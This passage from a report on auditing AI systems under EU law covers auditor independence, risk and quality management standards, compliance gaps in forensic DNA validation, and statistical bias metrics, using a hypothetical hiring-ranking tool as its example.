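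The fall in emissions is the finding least certain to carry over to AI audits. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants, so plants had reason to fear an accurate report. No authority can yet punish anyone for breaching the AI Act's high-risk requirements. More honest audits would give the authorities better information, but whether vendors then changed their tools would depend on the penalties.

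### What a certifier need not check

Independence does not help an auditor find faults in something the audit does not cover. In 2010, the French authorities established that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had made breast implants from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body appointed by PIP, had audited the company's quality system. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports TÜV's defence that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves.

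Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had inspected PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the medical devices directive required. The EU court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), states that a notified body such as TÜV had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But it had to take "all the steps necessary" to fulfil its obligations once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The judges added that a notified body's work was meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for compensation to national law.

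A French appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, but the country's highest court later overturned that judgment. In 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) announced the first finding by an appeal court that TÜV was liable. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that TÜV should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. The highest court has since confirmed that TÜV failed in its duties of control and vigilance, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper. The lawyers Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, summarise the court's 2024 rulings, which hold that a certifier can be liable for failing to carry out inspections that it should have made and that could have exposed the defect.

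The Schmitt ruling interprets an old directive and does not bind courts on the AI Act, but the two laws set up similar enough systems for a court to borrow its reasoning. Annex VII of the Act is stricter about testing, but a fraud like PIP's is still possible under it. For example, the maker of the stadium cameras might state in its file that it licensed two million photographs of faces but have invoices for only two hundred thousand. A notified body that reads the file but not the accounts could approve the data without breaching its duties. If it has seen the invoices, it has evidence of a problem and must investigate.

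The EU later made unannounced inspections compulsory for makers of medical devices, and the Commission now wants to abolish most of them. *Medizinprodukte* (July 2026), a press release from the German testing companies' association, TÜV-Verband, describes an open letter in which notified bodies oppose the plan. The association argues that under the plan, defects will often be found only after someone has raised a suspicion or been harmed. It also complains that the plan endangers the notified bodies' finances, so it is hardly neutral, but the PIP case supports its argument about defects. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, and TÜV-Verband called the result a missed chance for patient safety.

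### Independence rules in the two European laws

Article 31 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 31* page, requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The wording in myctrl.tools' *Article 31.4* still allows the body to use an assessed system in its own operations. Its managers and assessors may not design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or offer consulting that could compromise their judgment. The body must also document how it protects its impartiality.

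Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, set out in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, is more specific. The auditor of a very large platform may not have sold that platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* explains that the platform itself must verify that its auditor is capable and independent, following steps the Commission set out in a separate regulation.

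| Feature of the Gujarat reform | Notified bodies under the AI Act | Auditors under the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company assigns the auditor | No, except that the Commission assigns the work for systems the AI Office supervises | No |
| A central fund pays a fixed fee | No, the provider pays | No, the platform pays |
| Independent rechecks of a random sample | No, though authorities can evaluate a system themselves | No, though the Commission can investigate and vetted researchers can study the platform's data |
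| Extra pay for accuracy | No | No |

Both laws mostly regulate conflicts of interest outside the audit, such as consulting contracts, and leave the main one in place. Gujarat required recertification, could revoke auditors' licences, and had a rotation rule more than three times as strict as the ten-year limit for platforms, yet its auditors still falsely reported nearly three in ten readings. Large audit firms have more reputation to lose than a small Indian laboratory, so they may be more careful. Duflo and colleagues accept that a concentrated market gives auditors better incentives, but add that recent American experience shows this is not reliable without oversight.

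### Audit washing, audit capture and proposals for reform

Critics use the term "audit washing" for using an audit to make a system look trustworthy when the audit was too narrow or too lenient to justify that trust. Hartmann and colleagues think the risk comes mainly from paid auditors who cater to their clients. The vendor of the ranking tool could do this without saying anything false by commissioning a test that covers only first names and advertising the tool as "independently audited for bias".

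Hartmann and colleagues use "audit capture" to describe a company exploiting its market power to influence those who examine it. Few companies are large enough to need an audit under the Digital Services Act, so an audit firm that loses one as a client may lose much of its income from this work. This puts pressure on the firm even if nobody threatens it. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warn in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional auditors may also replace ambitious research methods with standard procedures, or dilute them through subcontracting and tight deadlines. They wrote before the first platform audits were complete, so this is a forecast based on the law and the industry.

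Reformers have mostly tried to remove auditors' side interests. The Counter Extremism Project (2021), a campaign organisation, asked the legislators to separate auditing from consulting, so that an auditor would not approve a platform to protect its consulting business. The 12-month rule partly does this. None of the five recommendations by Berendt and colleagues changes who chooses or pays the auditor. Their proposed delegated act would give a notified body access to the ranking tool's file and data. That would be a real improvement, but the vendor would still choose and pay that body, as Gujarat's plants chose and paid their auditors before the reform.

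Under a system closer to the Gujarat reform, providers would pay into a fund, and an authority would use it to appoint and pay notified bodies for several years at a time. The Commission is already set to appoint the bodies for systems under the AI Office, but not to pay them. By a rough estimate, which Duflo and colleagues call far from definitive, the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. An AI assessment would cost much more, and nobody has estimated the monetary value of the harm it might prevent.

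Random rechecks would probably need the least new legislation. EU product law already allows market surveillance authorities to test samples of products, and an authority could use that power to repeat the bias tests for one in five declarations of conformity. It could also recheck self-assessed tools, which have no outside auditor to assign.

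## Auditing risk management and quality management

An authority that rechecks the ranking tool can rerun the bias test and compare the numbers, but it cannot repeat the meeting at which the vendor's staff decided which risks mattered. Article 9 of the AI Act requires a process in which people identify what could go wrong, estimate how bad it would be and decide when they have done enough. Article 17 requires an organisation that can sustain such a process. An auditor usually arrives after the decisions have been made and works from the records.

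### One risk through the file

Article 9 requires the provider to identify and estimate risks, take measures against them, test the system, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider must also include risks that emerge from monitoring after the sale. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information for deployers. A vendor of recruitment software must therefore address a ranking that places working mothers lower, but probably not a recruiter's own dislike of them.

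CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard numbered prEN 18228, is the closest thing to a manual for these steps. It adapts product safety methods to AI. Its central document is the risk management file, which is the set of records and other documents that risk management produces. The draft takes this definition from the standard for medical devices. It treats risk as having two components, the probability of harm and the severity of that harm.

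Suppose the vendor wants to extend the ranking tool to nursing jobs, and its team records the risk that the tool marks down applicants with career breaks (the details and numbers are invented). The hazard is that the model has learned from earlier hires to count a gap against an applicant. The harm is that a nurse who spent two years at home with a child loses an interview. An auditor can confirm that the entry exists and check when the team made it and who took part. She can also ask whether the list of risks came from complaints, research on hiring and interviews with applicants, or only from a team brainstorm.

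To estimate the probability, the vendor takes 1,000 CVs from qualified nurses, adds a two-year gap to a copy of each, and ranks both sets against the same competitors. The tool shortlists 400 of the originals and 310 of the copies, which is 22.5% fewer. The auditor can repeat that calculation. For severity, the team chooses "moderate" on a five-step scale because a rejected nurse can apply elsewhere, though a nurse who has been out of work for a year might rate it differently. The auditor can check only that the scale defines "moderate" and that the team used the term consistently, for instance for a similar risk to disabled applicants.

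Under Article 9, the provider must first eliminate or reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible, then control what it cannot eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For example, engineers might delete the input "months without a job" and also hide employment dates from the model, since it could still infer the gap from them. An auditor with access to the code can check that the version on sale includes both changes. She should be suspicious of a file that goes straight from the risk to a warning in the instructions, since a warning costs far less than retraining a model.

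The team repeats the test, and the tool now shortlists 384 of the copies, a loss of 4%. The vendor's policy allows a loss of up to 5%, so the head of product accepts the remaining risk and signs. Article 9 requires providers to set metrics and thresholds in advance, so the auditor should first check when the 5% limit was set. If someone added it to the policy the day after the test produced 4%, the vendor chose a limit to suit the result. Version histories can show this, as long as the vendor's staff cannot edit them.

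### What the file leaves open

With good records, an auditor can establish that the vendor had a procedure, that its staff followed it, and that it led to these decisions about career breaks, but she cannot establish that the list of risks is complete. If the software misreads nurses' foreign diplomas and nobody on the team thought of that risk, the file will contain no sign that it was missed. A long list doesn't prove completeness either, because a team can pad it with trivial risks.

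She can still check the list for gaps against the example hazards annexed to CEN-CENELEC's draft and against incidents with similar tools. She could also ask a separate team to draw up its own list and use the overlap to estimate how many risks both have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next. If the vendor lists 20 risks, the other team lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every risk is equally easy to think of. In practice, both teams list the obvious risks and miss the obscure ones, so the number missing is probably higher.

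Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a value judgement. At a loss of 4%, the tool turns away 4,000 of every 100,000 nurses with a two-year gap whom it would otherwise have shortlisted. If human recruiters are harsher on career breaks, as the vendor may argue, that is a reason to prefer the tool to the recruiters, but it does not justify stopping at 4% if another month of work could halve the figure.

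The draft standard sets no acceptable levels of risk and leaves this judgement to the provider, who must "establish objective criteria for risk acceptability". The 5% limit is objective in that any two people who apply it will reach the same answer, but it may still be the wrong limit. The provider must also take account of the "state of the art", which the draft explains as what people in the field generally accept as good practice. A limit that every vendor uses is therefore easier to defend, even if it is lax.

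This problem is easier for makers of lifts, because they can count injuries and draw on decades of practice. The draft's annex on fundamental rights includes a section on setting criteria for interferences with those rights. But a court hearing a discrimination claim will ask whether the employer had a lawful justification for the disadvantage, and a limit in the vendor's policy does not supply one. An auditor can properly conclude only that the vendor met its own criterion, and stating the 5% limit beside that conclusion lets readers dispute the limit.

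### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Harmonised standards spare auditors some of these judgements. They are voluntary, but if a provider follows one that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal, the law presumes that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission describes this presumption of conformity as a shift in the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the provider's compliance has to disprove it. Without a standard, the provider has to show that its own methods are good enough. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, and the presumption is limited to those matches.

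Under the standard, an auditor checks whether a provider's measures meet a clause, which is much easier than judging whether they are adequate. A committee, JTC 21, decides in advance what counts as adequate for all providers. CEN and CENELEC set it up in 2021, and its experts come from industry, civil society and universities through the national standards bodies. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft the text, and the Commission reviews the finished version before citing it.

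Outsiders can see little of this work while it is going on. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, says that all projects in progress are confidential. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, has opened an inquiry into how open and inclusive the process is. The Ombudsman's letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, says that the Commission's reply of February 2026 clarified several aspects of its role but that important issues remain.

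### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286, the quality management standard that the Commission cited in October, took longer than planned. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast track for AI standards. If a draft passes its public enquiry, the standards bodies can publish it without a final vote and leave the comments for the next version.

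EN 18286 failed its enquiry in January 2026. According to ETUC, it fell short on both the number of national members in favour and the population-weighted vote, and it drew 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed an answer to each, and the committee met in London for five days in March to settle the disputed ones. The failure may have improved the standard, since on the fast track the committee would not have addressed those comments until after publication. A formal vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh's catalogue. Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption to 12 July and says the Commission cited the standard in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

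Article 17 requires written policies, procedures and instructions on, among other things, the provider's compliance strategy, design control, testing, data management, incident reporting, record-keeping and the responsibilities of managers. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, in iTeh's copy, had chapters on management responsibility, planning, staff and resources, development, operation, and the provider's review of its own performance. It also covered suppliers, changes to AI systems, and what to do when something fails to meet a requirement. An annex on consulting affected people about fundamental rights offered guidance only.

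Most of this is easy to audit. To check whether the vendor controls changes to the ranking tool, for example, the auditor can read the procedure, pick the March retraining, and ask for the request, the test report and the approval. If the approval is dated two days before the test report, she has clear evidence that the vendor approved the change before it had the report.

Nothing in EN 18286 limits how much an applicant may lose because of a career break. One vendor could tolerate a loss of 5% and its competitor 25%, and both could fully comply with the standard, with clear responsibilities, trained staff and complete records. The standard makes it more likely that a vendor which wants a fair tool will keep producing one, but it gives less assurance about a vendor with low ambitions for fairness.

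Annex ZA maps EN 18286 to the Act. CEN-CENELEC presents the standard as a route to conformity with Article 17 in particular, so the presumption of conformity covers the vendor's organisation and does not extend to the requirements for the system itself in Articles 9 to 15, such as those on training data, accuracy and human oversight. This can confuse buyers when a vendor advertises conformity with EN 18286, because the standard also deals with risks and data. Article 17 requires the quality management system to include risk management and data management, so an auditor will check that the vendor has procedures for both. Other standards cover whether those procedures satisfy Articles 9 and 10.

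BSI (2026), a British company that sells certification, draws the same distinction. Its webinar slides divide the assessment of AI in products into three tasks: assessing and monitoring the quality management system, reviewing the technical documentation, and verifying the models and data sets. EN 18286 concerns the quality management system.

### The drafts on risk, bias and data

| Standard | Subject | Status in late 2026 | Presumption under the Act |
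|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management for the AI Act | Published and cited | Yes, as far as Annex ZA reaches |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, after public enquiry | Not yet |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft | Not yet |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | In preparation | Not yet |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | AI management systems in general | Published | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Published | No |

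The draft standard on risk management went to public enquiry in May 2026. The Swedish standards body took comments until 1 July (SIS, 2026), while its German counterpart opened its comment period only in September and closed it on 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). If the draft drew as many comments as EN 18286, the committee has months of work left. The Commission must then approve the standard before anyone can rely on the presumption of conformity, and the duties for Annex III systems begin in a year.

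The drafts on bias and data sets are further behind. In February, the committee hoped to send both to the Commission by mid-June, before the drafts went to enquiry. DIN lists an English draft of the bias standard for November 2026 and still lists the data set standard as a project.

The bias standard covers only bias that the provider and deployer do not want, according to their own specification of the system, and this limit could matter for the ranking tool. The nurses' problem falls within the standard if the model learned from old hiring records to rank applicants with employment gaps lower. But if a hospital specified "continuous employment" as a selection criterion, the disadvantage to women would, on a literal reading, be intended and therefore outside the standard. Equality law would still apply.

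The data standard is to define how providers measure whether a data set is representative, relevant, complete and correct. James Davenport, who leads the working group for both drafts, outlined an earlier version in his slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. That version covers the stages from planning a data set to retiring it, and includes the independence of test data from training data. An auditor can check this independence fairly directly. If the vendor tested its tool on CVs from the same hospitals whose hiring records trained it, the results probably overstate how well it works.

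### ISO certificates

Many vendors will meanwhile show customers an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. This international standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes an organisation uses to direct its work with AI. Organisations must assess how their systems affect people, but they set their own objectives. The European Commission requested a separate standard, EN 18286, because it considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the quality management system in the Act. In early 2026, CEN and CENELEC held an enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. ETUC says nobody intends to harmonise it under the Act, so adoption would not create a presumption of conformity.

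*AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, includes ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. A buyer has more reason to trust a certificate from a body that meets those requirements. The certificate still covers only the management system, and an authority under the AI Act does not have to accept it as proof of anything. It is useful to the vendor in practice because much of the work can be reused for EN 18286, whose October 2025 draft included an annex mapping its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

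### Five reports that met a standard and missed its aims

American forensic laboratories have already produced audits that researchers could compare with a standard. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) studied ASB 018, a 2020 standard that sets out how a laboratory should validate DNA-analysis software before using it in criminal cases.

The software helps with samples that contain DNA from several people, such as a swab from a shoe. An analyst estimates how many people contributed, and the software calculates how much better the sample fits the hypothesis that the suspect is one of them than the hypothesis that the suspect is not. Validation is supposed to establish which kinds of sample give reliable results. Some judges have excluded results because the sample lay outside the range that the laboratory had validated, and one court counted compliance with the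 standards in the software's favour.

The researchers picked out every requirement in ASB 018 that used the word "shall" and gave each its most lenient reading. They then searched five public reports from four laboratories, totaling more than 280 pages, for passages that could satisfy each requirement. All five reports passed. When the researchers compared the reports with the aims they found in the standard and its factsheet, the reports fell short at every stage.

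| Aim of the standard | What the reports contained | Wording that allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Test the software together with the analyst | Two laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors. In New York, analysts guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. | Accuracy and user input are separate requirements |
| Decide in advance what performance is acceptable | Maryland described false negative rates of up to 16% "as expected" but had stated no limit | Laboratories need only "address" accuracy |
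| Test enough samples | To test whether repeated runs agree, Maryland used one sample and New York eight | "Sufficient" has no definition |
| Use failures to set limits on use | No report ruled out any type of sample | "Limitations" has no definition, and nobody has to state them |
| Let outsiders check the work | Reports described samples as "varying", often without ranges | The passage on outside scrutiny is not mandatory |

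Jin and colleagues chose lenient readings to find out what the wording permits, and an accreditation body might be stricter. Three of the reports are older than the standard, and only one claims to comply with it. All five concern the same software, and they come from a voluntary database that holds perhaps one in twenty of the American reports on it. Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses about such software. The study therefore cannot show how common these gaps are, but it does show that a laboratory could meet the standard without changing what it did before the standard existed.

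### Wording to look for in the European texts

The European rules are already better on one of these points. Article 9 requires providers to set thresholds before testing, and prEN 18228 has separate clauses on acceptability criteria and on the test plan, which must be in the risk management file. An auditor of the ranking tool can therefore object if the file contains no threshold. The final text should also require providers to date each criterion and explain any change to it, because otherwise a vendor could adjust the 5% limit after every test.

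The verb in a requirement also determines what the vendor has to do. A vendor can meet a requirement to "consider" career breaks by writing a sentence about them, but it can meet a requirement to "measure the effect of a two-year gap on the shortlist and record the result" only by taking the measurement. Words such as "sufficient", "appropriate" and "representative" are harmless if the provider must write down how it interprets them and why. The laboratories did not have to state which samples they expected to analyse, so nobody could check whether their test samples were representative. The equivalent statement for the ranking tool is a list of the jobs, countries and kinds of applicant the vendor expects, written before it chooses the test data.

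The separation of related requirements may be the hardest problem to avoid in Europe, because JTC 21 is writing separate standards for risk, bias, data and human oversight. To satisfy one standard, the vendor could test the ranking for bias without recruiters, and to satisfy another, it could check that recruiters can overrule the ranking. Neither test would show whether recruiters who see a biased ranking correct it. References between the standards could solve this, but they are hard to maintain while the drafts are still changing. The May 2026 draft on risk management refers to a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight, but by July Portail Qualité listed three.

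The texts should also specify who carries out each test and what happens after a failure. Many vendors will build on another company's model, and that company may have run some of the tests under conditions that favor the model. If the ranking tool fails for nursing jobs, a useful standard would require the vendor to fix the fault or remove nursing from the intended purpose. Under ASB 018, by contrast, the laboratories could describe errors as "not unexpected" and continue as before.

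### The case for auditing the process

Defenders of process audits can reply that output tests also miss things, such as how the vendor will handle its next update or what happens to complaints. For example, fifty nurses may have written to the vendor about career breaks, only for their messages to end up in a sales inbox. An auditor who reviews the vendor's complaint handling could find those messages in an afternoon, while one who only queries the tool would have to think of career breaks herself.

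ASB 018, for example, expects laboratories to do their own validation, but Jin and colleagues found signs in the DNA reports that the software's developer had done some of the validation, in whole or in part. In a memo in Colorado's report, the laboratory's quality director describes the developer as having submitted the summary and the data files. Tests of the software would not have revealed this, because the developer and the laboratory could run the same samples and get the same numbers. Who did the validation matters because the developer's staff may be better at operating the software than the analysts who will use it on real evidence. The clearest evidence of the breast implant fraud at PIP was also in paperwork, in the records of approved gel purchases.

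This is a good argument for examining how people work, but a weaker one for audits that only review written procedures. The auditor of the ranking tool could choose six releases herself, follow each from the request to the signed test report, and rerun one of the tests. With the vendor's consent, she could also plant a fault by giving its staff a copy of the tool that secretly penalises career breaks and asking them to put it through their normal release checks. If they catch the fault, she has evidence that the procedure can find faults of that kind, including in future versions. If they approve the copy for release, she has found a weakness that reading the handbook would not have revealed. Neither Annex VI nor Annex VII requires such an exercise.

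## Auditing a system for bias

Release checks can catch bias only if someone has decided how to measure it, and the AI Act leaves that decision to the provider. Article 10(2)(f) requires the provider to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The duty applies especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, for example when a vendor retrains its ranking tool on people whom recruiters hired from the tool's shortlists. Article 10(2)(g) requires the provider to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases it has identified.

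Neither provision sets a metric or a threshold. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the metrics the provider used for potentially discriminatory impacts, so an auditor can see what the vendor chose but has no legal standard for calling that choice wrong. *It's complicated* (2025), a legal analysis of the Act's fairness rules, notes that Article 10(2)(g) targets the input of algorithms. An auditor who keeps to that wording could confirm that the training data include enough nurses with career breaks without checking how the tool ranks them. Article 15 covers biased outputs, but only for systems that keep learning after the sale and might learn from their own mistakes.

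The draft European standard on bias may eventually provide a method. Until then, auditors have to take their criteria from discrimination law and statistics, which are hard to reconcile.

### What discrimination law asks

Under EU equality law, direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving a legitimate aim. For example, a tool that marks people down for career breaks disadvantages women if they take more breaks than men, even though sex is not one of its criteria.

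A claimant first has to present facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer then has to disprove it or justify the criterion. Statistics matter mainly in the first step. In 2021, for instance, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated an algorithm that the Dutch tax administration used to detect fraud in childcare allowances. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) reports that the institute worked only from tables that counted the algorithm's correct and incorrect past decisions for different groups. The institute's analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government.

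Whether a difference in selection rates is justified depends on facts that a table of those rates does not contain. A hospital might argue that nurses in intensive care need recent practice. A court would then ask whether a two-week refresher course would protect patients just as well. Depending on the answer, the same selection rates could be lawful on one ward and unlawful on another.

Even in the first step, the result depends on which applicants the auditor compares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ranking tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 men (30%) and 48 of 200 women (24%). Of these applicants, 500 men and 40 women applied for sales jobs, where the tool shortlists 40%, and the rest applied for office jobs, where it shortlists 20%. The tool shortlists men and women at the same rate within each type of job, so the whole gap comes from which jobs they applied for. An auditor who compares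 applicants only within each type of job finds no gap, while one who compares the totals does, and might go on to ask whether the vendor's job recommendations steered women towards office jobs.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, 2020) argue that an automated test for discrimination may be impossible in Europe because the law deliberately provides no fixed framework for one. They propose assessing automated discrimination more consistently while leaving judges free to interpret each case in context. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) compares the value judgements behind fairness metrics with the reasoning of the EU's Court of Justice and finds that both often leave those judgements implicit. This is a problem for the vendor as well as the applicants, since a vendor that wants to comply cannot look up how large a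 gap would lead a court to suspect discrimination.

Some scholars conclude that auditors should put much less weight on metrics. Zaccour and colleagues answer that even simple metrics can reveal disparities that would otherwise go unnoticed, and they treat a metric as a starting point for diagnosis, which seems right. A gap of six percentage points gives the auditor a reason to look for the career-break rule, but she cannot determine from it whether the system is lawful.

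### Four metrics

An auditor of the ranking tool is likely to meet four numbers. Here "suitable" means that the applicant would do the job well.

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Impact ratio | One group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group |
| False positive rate (FPR) | The share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool shortlists |
| False negative rate (FNR) | The share of suitable applicants whom the tool rejects |
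| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | The share of shortlisted applicants who are suitable |

To calculate the impact ratio, the auditor needs only the tool's decisions and each applicant's group. In the example, the ratio is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80. American enforcement agencies use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The tool just passes, but if it had shortlisted one fewer woman, the ratio would be 0.78.

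The other three metrics require knowing who was suitable, and employers rarely learn that about people they turned away. Vendors often have to use earlier managers' ratings instead. If those managers underrated women, a tool that copies their judgments will have low error rates, because the auditor is comparing it with the same biased ratings it learned from.

### How many applicants a test needs

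The 0.80 is an estimate from a limited number of people, so the auditor should calculate how far chance could have moved it. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√((1 − 0.24)/48 + (1 − 0.30)/300) ≈ 0.135.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of about 1.30. Dividing and multiplying 0.80 by this factor gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.61 to 1.04. The data are compatible with a tool that treats the sexes equally and with one that cuts women's chances by almost two fifths, so the auditor has not shown whether the tool discriminates.

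She can work out in advance how many people she needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 24%, at the conventional 5% significance level, each group must contain about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 0.06² ≈ 855 people.

With a sample of 1,000 men and 200 women, an auditor has only about a 40% chance of detecting a gap of this size. A vendor that wants a reassuring report can therefore test few people and announce that the difference was "not statistically significant". A careful auditor reports both the confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could reliably have detected.

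Small samples can even reverse an audit's finding. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending, using data on more than 25,000 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia. When the true gap between Black and white people was seven percentage points, over 10% of the samples of 1,000 people showed the wrong group at a disadvantage, as did a quarter of the samples of 500. Some of the variation between samples arose because the researchers retrained the model on 100 random splits of the data, so an auditor testing one finished model should see somewhat fewer reversals. Reversals almost never occurred when the model was highly biased.

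Impact ratios are less precise for small groups and for people who belong to several groups at once. Suppose 20 of the 200 women have a Turkish background and the tool shortlists four of them. Their impact ratio is 0.67, with an interval from roughly 0.28 to 1.61, and one more shortlisted woman would raise it to 0.83. If such women make up 2% of applicants, the auditor needs about 43,000 applications to find 855 of them. She could combine data from several years or employers, but would then be averaging across different versions of the tool and different jobs.

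Testing many small groups also produces false alarms. Suppose a tool gives everyone the same 30% chance of being shortlisted, and an auditor examines 14 groups of 50 people. By chance alone, the highest group rate will typically be about 41% and the lowest about 19%, so the lowest impact ratio will be around 0.46. The impact ratio makes this worse because it compares every group with whichever one happened to do best.

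### Why the metrics conflict

Metrics can disagree even when an auditor knows every number exactly, so collecting more data does not resolve the disagreement. This happens because three of them are linked arithmetically to the base rate, p, which is the share of a group's applicants who are suitable.

In a group of N applicants, pN are suitable, and the tool shortlists pN × (1 − FNR) of them. If precision is 70%, the shortlist contains three unsuitable people for every seven suitable ones. In general, it contains (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable people for each suitable one. Multiplying these two expressions gives the number of unsuitable people on the shortlist, and dividing that by all the unsuitable applicants, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

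FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates, and the tool has the same precision and the same false negative rate for both, then the false positive rates have to differ. Here are two invented groups of 1,000 applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Suitable applicants on the shortlist | 350 | 210 |
| Unsuitable applicants on the shortlist | 150 | 90 |
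| Precision | 70% | 70% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |

The vendor can truthfully report that shortlisted applicants from both groups are equally likely to be suitable, and that the tool overlooks suitable people equally often in each group. A critic can truthfully reply that an unsuitable applicant from Group A is more than twice as likely to get an interview as one from the other group, and that the impact ratio is 0.60, far below the four-fifths threshold. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no errors of the relevant kind.

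Correcting one metric changes the others. Suppose the vendor adds the next 100 applicants from Group B to the shortlist, of whom 40 are suitable. The impact ratio rises to 0.80, and the false positive rates move closer together, at 30% for Group A and 21% for Group B. But precision for Group B falls to 62.5%. The tool now leaves out 17% of the group's suitable applicants, compared with 30% in Group A, so a suitable applicant from Group A could now complain.

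An auditor therefore has to choose a metric, and her choice can decide whether the tool passes. She can reasonably base it on whom each kind of error harms. In hiring, a suitable applicant whom the tool rejects is harmed most, which favours comparing false negative rates. In a parole decision, a false positive can keep someone in prison who would not have reoffended. But the choice also depends on whether she trusts the records of suitability. If Group B's lower base rate only reflects decades of unfair ratings, equal error rates would preserve the unfairness, and the impact ratio is the better metric.

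In 2016, the newsroom ProPublica compared error rates by race in COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending, and reported a racial disparity. The tool's developer and some academics disputed the finding. Zaccour and colleagues blame such disputes largely on auditors' poor access to data. Better access would settle disagreements about the numbers, but two people with the same complete data can still disagree if one wants equal precision across groups and the other wants equal false positive rates. An auditor can at least choose a metric before seeing the results, explain the choice and publish the other metrics alongside it.

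### Article 4a and the "other parties"

Calculating any of these metrics for real applicants requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Data on sex and age are relatively easy to use, because they are not among the "special categories" of personal data whose use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits. Those categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation.

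The European Union's 2026 amendments moved the exception for bias work from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a, which providers can already use. It allows the provider of a high-risk system to process sensitive personal data as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict re-use, protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, control and document access, and record why the processing was necessary. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) applies the earlier version to recruitment. A vendor that collects applicants' ethnic origin to correct a bias can comply, but it breaks both the AI Act and the GDPR if it then uses the data for something else.

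Deployers of high-risk systems may now rely on the exception too, under the same conditions. This matters for hiring because the employer deals with the real applicants and may set the cut-off score. But Article 4a expressly creates no duty for deployers to test for bias, so an employer that would rather not know whether its system is biased can choose not to test.

One condition is that the provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An authority that checks the system a year later can verify the deletion from the logs, but it cannot repeat the calculation that led the provider to declare the bias corrected.

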